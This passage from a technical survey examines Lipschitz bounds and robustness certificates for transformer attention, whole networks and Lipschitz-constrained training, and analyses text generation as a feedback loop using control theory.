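so the change grows by at most the square root of the largest column sum of the attention map. Column $j$ adds up the attention that token $j$ receives from all queries. The largest column sum is $n$ in the example, but under uniform attention every column sums to 1 and the growth disappears. In a model that generates text, token $j$ can affect only the outputs from position $j$ onwards. The first token can therefore cause the full factor of $\sqrt n$, while the last can change only its own output.

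### Tokens of bounded length

Castin and colleagues also account for changes in the attention weights. They consider one head whose tokens all have length at most $R$, so that no logit exceeds $S=\|A\|R^2$ in absolute value. For small movements, the change in output $i$ is at most

$$\|W_V\|\Big((1+S)\Big(\sum_ja_{ij}\|\varepsilon_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}+S\|\varepsilon_i\|\Big).$$

The first term covers the moving values and keys, which many queries can share. The last covers the moving query, which affects only its own output and so does not grow with $n$. Adding up over all outputs gives the Lipschitz bound

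$$\|W_V\|\big(\sqrt n\,(1+S)+S\big).$$

The published theorem's bound, $\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\big(S^2(4n+1)+n\big)^{1/2}$, grows at the same rate but has a larger constant. In the earlier comparison with three scalar tokens, it gave 624, while the formula above gives 275. Part of the difference comes from the factor $4n+1$, since the paper's proof needs only $n+1$.

No proof can remove the $\sqrt n$ from the bound for contexts of practical length. Castin and colleagues place one token at $Ru$, where $u$ is an eigenvector of $A$, and all the others at $Ru/2$ or at $-Ru$, depending on the sign of the eigenvalue. Nearly all attention then goes to the single token. With $W_V$ equal to the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}$ as long as $n\le1+e^{2\gamma R^2}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. They report values of $\gamma R^2$ between about 100 and 1,000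 for GPT-2 and BERT, so even at the lower value this bound applies to contexts of up to more than $10^{86}$ tokens.

This lower bound lacks the factor $S$, but some weight matrices attain that factor. Let each logit be the first coordinate of the query times the third coordinate of the key. Place 998 tokens at $(10,0,0)$ and one each at $(0,9.93,1.2)$ and $(0,-9.93,1.2)$. Each of the 998 queries splits its attention almost equally between the last two tokens. Moving one of those two tokens by a small $\delta$ along the third axis changes its logit by $10\delta$ and each of the 998 outputs by about $50\delta$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at least about 1,560. The upper bound here is 3,294, which is at most about twice the true value.

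The factor $S$ vanishes for most arrangements of very large tokens. Castin and colleagues fix an arrangement in which every query has a unique largest logit, then scale up all the tokens. In the limit, each query attends to a single token, the weights stop changing under small perturbations, and the norm of the derivative is at most $\sqrt n\,\|W_V\|$. Arrangements with tied logits have probability zero, but a certificate for a whole region must still cover them, and attention changes fastest near a tie. Trained attention also spreads over several tokens, so Castin and colleagues call this limit an oversimplified model.

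### A limit for very long contexts

The growth with $\sqrt n$ eventually stops, because one token cannot attract every query away from an unlimited number of competitors. All logits lie between $-S$ and $S$, so no attention weight exceeds $e^{2S}/n$ and no column sum exceeds $e^{2S}$. Replacing $\sqrt n$ by $e^S$ in the bound gives

$$\|W_V\|\big(e^S(1+S)+S\big)$$

for every context length. Castin and colleagues state the larger bound $\|W_V\|(1+3S)e^{2S}$, which follows from computations by Geshkovski and colleagues.

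Any bound that holds for every context length must grow exponentially in $\gamma R^2$. When $n$ is close to $e^{2\gamma R^2}$, one token can receive half of every token's attention, with the other half spread over all the remaining tokens. The softmax weights are then most sensitive, and Castin and colleagues show that the Lipschitz constant is at least about $\tfrac12\gamma R^2e^{\gamma R^2}$. If $A$ is minus the identity, then $\gamma R^2=S$ and this lower bound is about half the upper bound. At the logit sizes of trained models, the length-independent bound is so large that only the $\sqrt n$ bound is useful.

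Castin and colleagues also prove a $\sqrt n$ bound for masked attention, where each output depends only on the token at its position and earlier tokens. Their claim that the length-independent bound carries over unchanged is false as stated. If $A=0$ and $W_V$ is the identity, each output is the average of the tokens so far, and the claimed Lipschitz constant is 1. With two tokens, however, moving the first by $\delta$ moves the outputs by $\delta$ and $\delta/2$, a change of norm $1.118\,\delta$. The proof bounds the change in each output by the change in the token at the same position, but the output also depends on earlier tokens.

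For Euclidean distance, the claim holds with a different constant. Each weight in row $i$ of a masked attention map is at most $e^{2S}/i$. By Hardy's inequality, the Euclidean norm of a sequence's running averages is at most twice that of the sequence itself, which leads to the bound $\|W_V\|\big(2(1+2S)e^{2S}+S\big)$ for every $n$. The claim also covers distances that add up the absolute changes of all tokens, but no constant works for every $n$ in that case. In the averaging example, moving the first token changes the outputs by $\delta,\delta/2,\delta/3$ and so on, and the sum of these changes grows like $\log n$.

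### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues computed the norm of a trained attention layer's Jacobian at the inputs produced by texts from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. The texts ranged from 2 to 100 tokens, with ten for each even length. The Jacobian is too large to store, so they found its norm by repeated multiplication with vectors.

In BERT, with and without a mask, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the norm grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. From 2 to 100 tokens, $n^{1/4}$ grows by a factor of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for $\sqrt n$. If the column sums determine this growth rate, the token that receives the most attention would receive about $\sqrt n$ in total, but the experiments did not measure this.

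Artificial inputs built like those in the lower-bound proof produced growth at the rate $\sqrt n$. For BERT, their tokens were about as long as real ones, so the worst-case rate is possible at ordinary token sizes. For the random GPT-2, the tokens had to be longer, with length 100 instead of about 28.

In the pretrained GPT-2, the norm sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text. Castin and colleagues attribute this to the learned position vectors, which make the magnitude of the normalized tokens depend on the length of the text. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$. But all these measurements are for single inputs of at most 100 tokens, so they are weak evidence about contexts of 100,000 tokens and do not bound the worst case.

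### Measuring the most affected token

Emadi's norm measures the largest change in any one token. In this norm, the input and output of the opening example both change by $\delta$ for every $n$. The bound described earlier for a set of inputs does not contain $n$ either. For one head, it is $1+2S$ when the weight matrices have norm 1 and $S$ bounds the logits.

For a sequence change $\Delta X$ with tokens $\Delta x_i$, the two norms satisfy

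$$\frac{\|\Delta X\|_F}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;\max_i\|\Delta x_i\|\;\le\;\|\Delta X\|_F .$$

If attention has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the worst-token norm, its Euclidean constant is at most $\sqrt n\,L$. The opening example shows that the conversion can require the full factor of $\sqrt n$. The table compares the bounds for $\|W_V\|=1$, using the smaller of the two Euclidean bounds for unmasked attention. The last row is for normalized tokens with $d=1{,}024$, $d_K=64$ and weight matrices of norm 1.

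| Limit $S$ on the logits | Euclidean, 1,000 tokens | Euclidean, a million tokens | Euclidean, any length | Worst token, any length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 5 | 195 | 895 | 895 | 11 |
| 128 | 4,207 | 129,128 | about $5\times10^{57}$ | 257 |

The worst-token norm is the natural choice for a single next-token prediction, because the prediction depends only on the last token's final vector. In a layer, that vector moves by at most $L$ times the largest input movement, which is at most the Euclidean norm of the whole input change. The bound therefore has no factor of $\sqrt n$, even if one measures the perturbation in the Euclidean norm. The factor appears only when one adds up changes over many outputs, as in a guarantee for a whole generated sequence or for a loop that feeds all tokens back. Accordingly, Emadi presents the length-free results as statements about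 the worst token only.

The norm also determines which perturbations a certificate covers. If each of a million tokens moves by 0.001, the Euclidean size of the perturbation is 1. A Euclidean certificate with radius 0.1 does not cover that perturbation, although it does cover moving one token by 0.1.

Quadratic constraints tend to lead to Euclidean norms because they contain sums of squares. A semidefinite program can still prove a worst-token bound by treating one output at a time. For output $i$, it searches for coefficients $\lambda_j\ge0$ with $\|\Delta o_i\|^2\le\sum_j\lambda_j\|\Delta x_j\|^2$, which implies a worst-token constant of $\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j}$ for that output. For an average with fixed weights $a_{ij}$, the choice $\lambda_j=a_{ij}$ works. These weights sum to 1, so the constant is 1 for any $n$.

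### Contexts as distributions of tokens

Another way to remove $n$ from the bound is to describe a context by the proportion of its tokens at each point in space. This description ignores token order, and contexts of different lengths can then be compared using the Wasserstein distance. Castin and colleagues use this approach to obtain a bound that doesn't depend on context length, for tokens of bounded norm.

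*Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (Cole, Nelsen and Furuya, 2026) drops the limit on token length. It requires only that the distribution of tokens be sub-Gaussian, meaning that the share of tokens longer than $R$ is at most $\alpha e^{-R^2/\beta}$ for some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Without some such condition, the exponentials in the softmax could have an infinite average. The paper proves that attention increases the length of a token at most linearly, so its output is again sub-Gaussian and can be passed to further layers.

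On these distributions, they prove a weaker property than a Lipschitz bound. If two contexts are at Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$, the outputs are at distance at most $C\varepsilon^{\gamma}$, with an exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. This is Hölder continuity. The proof cuts off all tokens longer than some $R$. The cut causes an error of order $e^{-k_2R^2}$, while the Lipschitz constant on the remaining tokens is of order $e^{k_1R^2}$. Choosing $R$ so that the two errors match gives, up to a logarithmic factor,

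$$e^{-k_2R^2}=e^{k_1R^2}\varepsilon\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \text{error}\approx\varepsilon^{\,k_2/(k_1+k_2)} .$$

The exponent can be very small. For $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\|A\|=1$, the published constants give $\gamma=1/21$. Halving the bound on the output distance then requires an input distance about two million times smaller. Cole and colleagues did not try to optimize the exponent, and for several layers they prove only that some positive exponent exists.

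They also study how well $N$ independently drawn tokens represent the distribution they come from. For $d\ge3$, after the tokens pass through a transformer, the expected error shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$ if they are bounded and as $N^{-\gamma/d}$ if they are sub-Gaussian, up to logarithmic factors. At GPT-2's width of $d=768$, the factor $N^{-1/d}$ is still 0.98 with a million tokens, so this guarantee is useless. For one layer of cross-attention, in which separate queries attend to the context, the error from sampling the context shrinks much faster, as $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, if all tokens are bounded.

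These results omit masks and normalization layers, and the tokens in a text are not independent. Cole and colleagues note that attention in a pre-norm transformer receives only bounded tokens, so the earlier results for bounded tokens apply there. Their results are more relevant to the first layer of a post-norm transformer, whose input can be unbounded.

### The size of the semidefinite program

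The time to compute a certificate can grow much faster than the bound. Ataei's certificate for one head of GPT-2 uses a moment matrix in which each token adds 192 coordinates and one attention weight, and one more row holds the constant 1. The table gives the median solving times when the query also moves.

| Query position, counted from 0 | Tokens read | Coordinates and weights | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
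| 4 | 5 | 965 | 22 seconds |
| 8 | 9 | 1,737 | 115 seconds |
| 12 | 13 | 2,509 | 382 seconds |

From 5 to 13 tokens, the matrix side grows by a factor of 2.6 and the solve time by a factor of 17, so time grows roughly as the cube of the matrix side. These solves needed less than 18 gigabytes of memory, but memory use depends on the formulation. A general modelling tool that rewrote the program before solving it used up 186 gigabytes on a single instance with nine tokens.

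For 1,000 tokens, the matrix would have 193,001 rows. Storing one copy in double precision would take about 300 gigabytes, or half that if the program exploits symmetry, and a solver needs several matrices of this size. If the time kept growing cubically, one certificate would take about five and a half years. This estimate extrapolates from only three sizes, but it is so large that faster hardware alone will not make the method practical for long contexts.

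Ataei's sparser program has one small matrix per key. Each contains the constant, the movements of the query and of that key, and the key's attention weight, so it has at most 386 rows and columns. For 1,000 tokens, the small matrices together have about 250 times fewer entries than the large matrix, and their total size grows linearly with context length.

The sparser program omits products between the movements of different keys. The head's output and logits can be expressed without them, since each logit involves only the query and one key. The proof that the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius does not require them either, so the same error bound holds. But the program also drops constraints that involve several keys at once, such as the condition that the products of all attention weights with one token's movement sum to that movement. Dropping these constraints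 can loosen the certificate, and Ataei has not measured by how much.

The two faster methods described earlier, the greedy interval bound and the exact solution for a fixed query, already scale to long contexts. For tokens with eight coordinates, the exact solution took 0.11 seconds with ten keys and 115 seconds with 10,000.

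## Bounds for whole transformers

The simplest way to bound a whole transformer is to combine the bounds of its components. Luo and colleagues prove the two rules this requires. When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. When a network adds the outputs of two functions that receive the same input, their constants add. Over many layers, the resulting bound can become extremely large.

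### Multiplying through depth

In the attention half of a pre-norm layer, the branch with normalization and attention has Lipschitz constant at most $L_{\text{norm}}L_{\text{attention}}$, and the residual connection adds 1. The feedforward half has the same form. The two halves run one after the other, so Emadi obtains

$$L_{\text{layer}}\;\le\;(1+L_{\text{norm}}L_{\text{attention}})(1+L_{\text{norm}}L_{\text{feedforward}}).$$

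The constants for attention and the feedforward layer only need to hold for normalized tokens. All constants use the worst-token norm, so the bound does not depend on context length.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) infers that a transformer has no global Lipschitz constant from Kim and colleagues' proof that attention has none. That inference fails for a pre-norm transformer with $\epsilon>0$, because its attention layers receive only normalized tokens.

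For $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is 316. If the other two constants are 1, the bound is $317^2$, or about $10^5$, for one layer and $317^{24}$, or about $10^{60}$, for 12 layers. If $L_{\text{norm}}$ were 1, the bound would be 4 for one layer and about 17 million for 12, so the steepness of normalization near zero accounts for about 53 of the 60 powers of ten. With $L_{\text{norm}}=316$ and the earlier single-head attention bound of 257 instead of 1, the 12-layer bound rises to about $10^{89}$.

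If normalization comes after the residual addition ("post-norm"), Emadi's bound for every layer but the first is $L_{\text{norm}}^2(1+L_{\text{attention}})(1+L_{\text{feedforward}})$, or about 400,000 in the same example. The two bounds are similar, but in Emadi's experiments all three pre-norm runs reached a loss of about 4.5, while two of the three post-norm runs stalled near 7.7. In the stalled runs, the weight gradients in the first 34 blocks had norms of at most $7\times10^{-6}$, compared with 0.04 in the last block. The bounds don't reveal this problem because they limit only how much signals can grow, not how much they can shrink. Emadi withdrew an earlier rule for scaling weights with depth after reviewers found an error in its derivation.

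### Which worst cases can coincide

A transformer can roughly reach the bound of $10^{60}$. Suppose the text has a single token and every attention and feedforward layer returns the normalized token unchanged. Each half layer then computes $x+N(x)$, where $N$ is RMSNorm. A token at zero stays at zero, where every normalization is steepest, so the derivative of the whole network at zero is about $10^{60}$.

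But this slope applies only to extremely small changes. A token of RMS size $10^{-6}$ grows to 0.0003 after one half layer, 0.1 after two and 1.1 after three. By then it has left the steep region, and each remaining half layer adds only about 1. The final size is about 22, which is 22 million times the initial change. The full slope applies only to changes of about $10^{-60}$ or smaller, which single-precision arithmetic can't represent because its smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$.

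For larger input changes, limiting the size of each update gives a tighter bound. Each of the 24 half layers adds a vector of RMS size at most 1, so a token's final vector is within RMS distance 24 of its initial vector. Two inputs at distance $\delta$ therefore produce outputs at most $\delta+48$ apart. For $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 48.01, while the Lipschitz bound is $10^{58}$.

For tokens of ordinary size, the worst cases of different layers cannot all occur together in this network. Two tokens of RMS size 1 that point in slightly different directions both grow to size 25, and the angle between them stays the same, so the distance between them grows by a factor of 25. Multiplying the layers' constants for tokens of size 1 or more gives $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. The product is so much larger because it assumes that the last normalization is as sensitive as the first, although the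 tokens have size 24 by then and the sensitivity has fallen to $1/24$.

Layers can also cancel each other's effects. In Emadi's example, $x_{k+1}=x_k+(-1)^ka\,x_k$, every second step shrinks $x$. With $a=\tfrac12$, 24 steps multiply $x$ by $0.75^{12}$, or about 0.03. The product of the step bounds is $1.5^{24}$, or about 17,000, because it ignores the signs.

Some of the excess is easy to remove. Emadi adds the constants of the attention heads in a layer. Luo and colleagues' rule for layers that join several outputs into one vector gives a smaller value, the square root of the sum of the squared constants. For 12 heads with equal constants, this replaces a factor of 12 with about 3.5. If attention dominates the bound, the change reduces it by a factor of about 3 million over 12 layers, which is still small compared with $10^{60}$.

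### Training to a Lipschitz target

A designer can limit the weights throughout training so that the bound stays small, instead of bounding a finished model. LipsFormer guaranteed its bound only at the start of training. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues enforced theirs after every training step.

They removed layer normalization, QK normalization and soft-capping, and made three other changes to the architecture:

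- Each residual connection computes the weighted average $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\,\text{branch}(x)$, with $\alpha=1/24$ in a network with 24 branches.
- Attention divides the query-key product by $d_K$ instead of $\sqrt{d_K}$, and its output by 3. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most 1 if the tokens have RMS size at most 1 and the weight matrices have norm at most 1. The division by 3 is needed because each token affects the queries, keys and values.
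- The activation is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope, 1.1289.

Replacing the residual sum $x+f(x)$ with the weighted average $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f(x)$ can stop the Lipschitz bound from growing with depth. If the branch $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, the average has constant at most $1+\alpha(K-1)$, which is 1 when $K=1$. When $K=2$ and $\alpha=1/24$, the bound for 24 branches is about 2.7, compared with $3^{24}$, or about $3\times10^{11}$, for ordinary residual connections.

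The optimizer also matters. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, limits the norm of each update to the learning rate $\eta$. If weight decay also multiplies the matrix by $1-\lambda\eta$ at every step, then at norm $1/\lambda$ the decay removes as much as the update can add, so the norm cannot grow past $1/\lambda$. AdamW, the usual optimizer, has no such limit on its updates. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways to control the singular values of a weight matrix, the largest of which is its norm.

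| Method | Effect on the singular values | Enforces a limit with Muon? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | shrinks all by the same factor | yes |
| Spectral weight decay | shrinks only the largest | not one chosen in advance |
| Spectral normalization | rescales all so that the largest meets the limit | yes, to within about 10% in practice |
| Stiefel projection | pushes all towards the same value | yes |
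| Spectral hammer | sets the largest to the limit | no, because several can grow in one step |
| Spectral soft cap | shrinks large ones more than small ones | yes |
| Spectral hard cap | cuts large ones to the limit | approximately |

The soft cap applies the polynomials $x-cx^3$ and then $x+cx^3$ to the matrix. Polynomials with only odd powers act directly on the singular values, so the program does not have to compute those values. Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable $c$ keeps the norm within the limit at each step.

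In 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon gave lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. For classifiers trained with Muon, only spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay's accuracy.

### Accuracy against the bound

The limit did not visibly hurt a small model's performance. A transformer with 2 million parameters and three blocks, trained to predict characters in Shakespeare's works, had a reported Lipschitz bound below 2. It reached 60% accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29. The best model in the sweep had a bound of 6.02 and a loss of 1.20. A larger published baseline had a higher loss of 1.47, but it used AdamW and may not have been well tuned.

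The drawback was large for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. In the table, accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. The last column gives the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
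| LipsFormer | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

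The model that matched the baseline had a bound of $10^{264}$ and needed four times as many training tokens. The weight limits did replace the usual stabilizing measures, since the same architecture diverged without the limits. The LipsFormer figure is not comparable with the others because it uses the Euclidean norm of the whole sequence. Newhouse and colleagues also used the head dimension, 128, in place of the number of tokens in Qi and colleagues' formula, so the figure is not a valid bound for contexts longer than 128 tokens.

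The bound of 10 limits only the RMS change over all the output scores, one for each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single score could change by up to 224 times the RMS change. The published formula for feedforward branches also divides by 1.1289, although the activation already includes this division. If the program uses the same formula, the bound of 10 should be about 6% higher, and the bound for the Shakespeare model may exceed 2. The larger bounds would change by at most a factor of about 4.

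The bound reaches $10^{264}$ because nothing in these models resets the size of a token. The calculation must track the maximum token size each layer could receive. With all matrix norms at 16, this maximum can grow by a factor of about 4.5 in an attention branch and 10 in a feedforward branch, reaching about $10^{20}$ after 12 layers. The Lipschitz bound of each attention layer grows with the square of this maximum, so the exponent of the total bound grows roughly as the square of the depth.

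Better limits on token size would not help enough. Even if no token exceeded an RMS size of 160, the largest activation observed, the same formulas would still give a bound of about $10^{107}$.

The gradient-step layers of Furuya and colleagues avoid the product, at least for changes in the query, but choosing their step sizes also requires tracking token sizes through the network.

### Layer-by-layer semidefinite programs

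Newhouse and colleagues left tighter, LipSDP-style bounds to future work. Researchers have already made LipSDP practical for deeper feedforward networks. The LipSDP matrix has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it, because each layer interacts only with its neighbours. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses this structure to replace the large matrix condition with one small condition per layer.

Let the network have weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_N$ and activations with slopes between 0 and 1, and let $\Lambda_i$ be the diagonal matrix of multiplier weights for layer $i$. Start with $M_0=I$ and compute

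$$M_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\Lambda_iW_iM_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^{\top}\Lambda_i\qquad\text{for }i=1,\dots,N-1 .$$

If all $M_i$ have only positive eigenvalues, the Lipschitz constant is at most the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_NM_{N-1}^{-1}W_N^{\top}$. For fixed $\Lambda_i$, these conditions are equivalent to the original one. The algorithm chooses the $\Lambda_i$ one layer at a time, so the amount of computation grows linearly with depth, but the bound can be looser than if it chose them all together.

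The matrices $M_i$ encode which directions the earlier layers can stretch. For example, let $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$. The product of norms is 100, but no direction is stretched twice. With $\Lambda_1=\mathrm{diag}(0.02,2)$, the formula gives $M_1=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,1)$ and a Lipschitz bound of 10, which is exact for ReLU.

Treating the layers separately would lose this gain. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) proves that the best result of a separate program for layer $k$ is the squared norm of $W_k$. Multiplying the results therefore gives the product of norms again.

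*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) adapts the method to a ball of inputs. The algorithm bounds each neuron's input over the ball and uses only the slopes that can occur in that range. For example, a hyperbolic tangent whose input stays above 2 has a slope of at most about 0.07. In the two-neuron example $\varphi(x)-\varphi(x+b)$, if both ReLUs stay active throughout the ball, both slopes are exactly 1 and the bound falls from 1 to 0. In the paper's experiments, the bounds approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrank, so they were nearly exact for small balls.

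These methods assume feedforward networks whose activations act on each coordinate separately. No published semidefinite program seems to bound a complete transformer, and nobody seems to have extended the layer-by-layer decomposition to attention. Ataei's semidefinite programs bound single attention heads. Havens and colleagues certified whole vision transformers, but with norm bounds and a modified architecture. Verifiers based on linear bounds handle complete but small models.

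Splitting the program by layer would keep computation from growing rapidly with depth, but it would still grow with context length. Attention mixes tokens, so $M_i$ would need a row for every coordinate of every token. For 1,000 tokens with 768 coordinates each, $M_i$ would have 768,000 rows and take up 4.7 terabytes in double precision. Using a single number per token would make the matrix small but discard the directional information that made the two-layer example exact.

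A program for a transformer would also need to know the range of the queries and keys in each layer, because their products satisfy useful constraints only on bounded sets. Xu and Sivaranjani's method of passing ranges from layer to layer could supply these ranges. But unless the ranges stayed narrow, they would grow with depth, as did the token sizes that led to the bound of $10^{264}$.

### Loose bounds and fragile models

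A large upper bound does not show that a model is fragile. Newhouse and colleagues cite their model's small activations as evidence that it operates far from the worst case. The activations show that the limits on token size are loose for ordinary text, but they do not measure sensitivity. A small change in the input can sharply change attention's output, even though the output stays within the range of the value vectors.

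Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness more directly by perturbing images to cause errors in two small classifiers, one trained to a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both had an accuracy of about 45% on the original images, but the classifier with the smaller bound lost accuracy more slowly as the perturbations grew. The two were also trained with different optimizers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

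A local certificate can also be much smaller than a global one. In the single-token network, the derivative is about $10^{60}$ at zero but only 25 at a token of RMS size 1. A certificate for a particular text does not need to cover a token at zero if we can prove that no token gets close to zero. A model with an enormous global bound can therefore have a useful local bound, although that bound still has to be computed. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may require a different architecture or an approach that goes beyond global Lipschitz bounds.

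## Text generation as a feedback loop

The bounds so far cover a single pass through the network. To write text, a language model runs once per token. It maps the context to logits, a selection rule picks a token, and that token's embedding joins the context for the next pass. This forms a feedback loop, and if the loop is unstable, a small change can keep growing from token to token.

### The loop in control form

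Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, describe a model with a window of $C$ tokens as a system whose state is the window. If $x_1,\dots,x_C$ are the vectors that represent its tokens, from oldest to newest, one step is

$$x_j(t+1)=x_{j+1}(t)\quad(j<C),\qquad x_C(t+1)=f\big(x_1(t),\dots,x_C(t)\big)+n(t).$$

The function $f$ contains the transformer and the selection rule, and $n(t)$ is the randomness of sampling.

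All equations except the last only shift the window. This splits the loop into a linear chain of delays and a nonlinear function $f$, the form that robust control requires. Each token stays in the window for $C$ steps, so the chain has gain $\sqrt C$ in the Euclidean norm. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below 1. Here the theorem requires $f$ to have a Lipschitz constant below $1/\sqrt C$, or about 0.03 for a window of 1,000 tokens. In the worst-token norm the delays have gain 1, so a constant below 1 is enough, but most of the bounds for trained language models in the previous section were far above 1.

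The IQC theorem can use information about $f$ beyond its gain. It requires the loop's equations to have a solution, which they always do here because each token depends only on earlier ones. The theorem's other assumptions fit text generation less well.

The theorem needs signals in a fixed space, but without a limit on the context, the state gets longer with every token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, notes that such a system never returns to an earlier state, so the usual results on long-run distributions do not apply directly. A sliding window fixes the dimension, but the prompt eventually drops out of it. (A recurrent model keeps a state of fixed size instead.)

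The theorem also concerns signals of finite energy, which die out over time, whereas each new token in a text is about as large as the last. Engineers usually solve this problem by measuring deviations from a steady state. But the steady state of a text generator is one token repeated forever, so proving convergence to it would only show that the generator ends up in a repetition loop. Comparing two runs avoids this, but requires a meaningful notion of a small difference. Two distinct tokens are always some minimum distance apart, so the difference between two texts cannot shrink gradually to zero. Distance between vectors is also a poor measure of difference in meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

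### Two tokens and three selection rules

How much the selection rule matters is easiest to see with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a model that reads only the latest token $x$. Let the logit of token 1 exceed that of token 0 by $ax+b$. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of token 1 is then

$$p(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-(ax+b)/\tau}} .$$

Suppose first that the loop feeds back the expected token, $x_{t+1}=p(x_t)$, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The slope of $p$ is $\frac a\tau p(1-p)$, and its absolute value is at most $|a|/(4\tau)$. If $|a|<4\tau$, the loop is a contraction and converges to the same number from every starting value. No larger bound on $|a|$ works for every $b$, because with $b=-a/2$ the slope at the fixed point $x=\tfrac12$ is exactly $a/(4\tau)$. The game-learning loops described earlier also feed back probabilities, which is why stability proofs work for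 them.

Greedy selection picks token 1 if $ax+b>0$ and token 0 otherwise. It is the zero-temperature limit of softmax. Its output jumps at ties, so it has no finite incremental gain, but it still satisfies one incremental quadratic constraint, that the inner product of the logit change and the output change is nonnegative. This is the co-coercivity of softmax with its constant reduced to zero. The jump is harmless if the only possible inputs are exactly 0 and 1, but rounding errors and small changes elsewhere in the network can push a logit across a tie.

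With sampling, the next token is 1 with probability $p(x)$. If $\pi_t$ is the probability that token $t$ is 1, then

$$\pi_{t+1}=p(0)+\big(p(1)-p(0)\big)\pi_t .$$

The difference between two starting distributions shrinks by the factor $|p(1)-p(0)|$ at each step. For a given $a$, this factor is largest at $b=-a/2$, where it equals $\tanh(|a|/4\tau)$. This maximum is always below 1, so the distributions converge at every positive temperature.

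The table shows all three rules for $a=8$, $b=-4$ and $\tau=1$, where $|a|$ is twice the limit for a contraction.

| Selection rule | Behaviour of the loop |
|---|---|
| Expected token | settles near 0.02 or near 0.98, depending on the start |
| Greedy | repeats its first token forever |
| Sampling | probability of token 1 approaches 1/2 from any start; the difference shrinks by 3.6% per step |

Sampling stabilizes the distribution but doesn't stabilize the text itself. In the example, a token repeats about 56 times on average before the text switches to the other one, and two runs with independent random draws eventually agree at only half of positions. At $\tau=0.25$, the difference between two starting distributions takes about 3 million tokens to halve. Convergence is fastest at $a=0$, where it takes one step because the next token doesn't depend on the tokens already generated.

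Two sampled runs eventually produce the same text if they share their random numbers. Once they pick the same token, they stay identical, because this model remembers only the last token. With a longer window, earlier differences remain in the window after the runs pick the same token. If every token has at least $q$ times its probability under a uniform choice, the distance between two distributions over windows of $C$ tokens is multiplied by at most $1-q^C$ every $C$ steps. In the example $q$ is 0.036, so for $C=1{,}000$ the guaranteed reduction $q^C$ is about $10^{-1444}$. Selection rules that exclude unlikely tokens make $q$ zero, which removes the guarantee.

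### Feeding back the expected token in trained models

Some recent reasoning methods feed back the expected embedding instead of a sampled token, to keep several continuations open. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied this loop in released models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The model reads a fixed prompt followed by one vector $x$, and the average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, becomes the next $x$. This keeps the state at a fixed size, unlike in ordinary generation.

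If the input and output embeddings are the same, the loop's derivative is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token distribution, divided by the temperature and multiplied by the network's Jacobian. As with attention over a fixed memory, the norm of the covariance is at most $D^2/4$ if no two embeddings are more than $D$ apart. If the Jacobian's norm is at most $L$, the loop is a contraction for temperatures above $D^2L/4$.

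For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, $D$ is 1.21, and this threshold is at least 2,700 based on the Jacobians that Jones measured. Without any intervention in the network, chaos occurred only at temperatures up to about 1.9. The contraction condition is valid, but its threshold is more than a thousand times higher than the highest temperature at which chaos was observed.

If the transformer returned its input unchanged, the loop would be attention over a fixed memory of token embeddings. Jones shows that an energy falls at every step of this simplified loop, which rules out cycles and chaos. Cycles and chaos both occur with the real transformer. In one range of temperatures and steering-vector strengths, 30% of the settings were chaotic in a finite test, and about three quarters of a sample of these stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. Chaos makes the generated text sensitive to tiny errors. Grouping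 the same requests into different batches changes only the rounding, but it changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and in 7 of 192 periodic ones.

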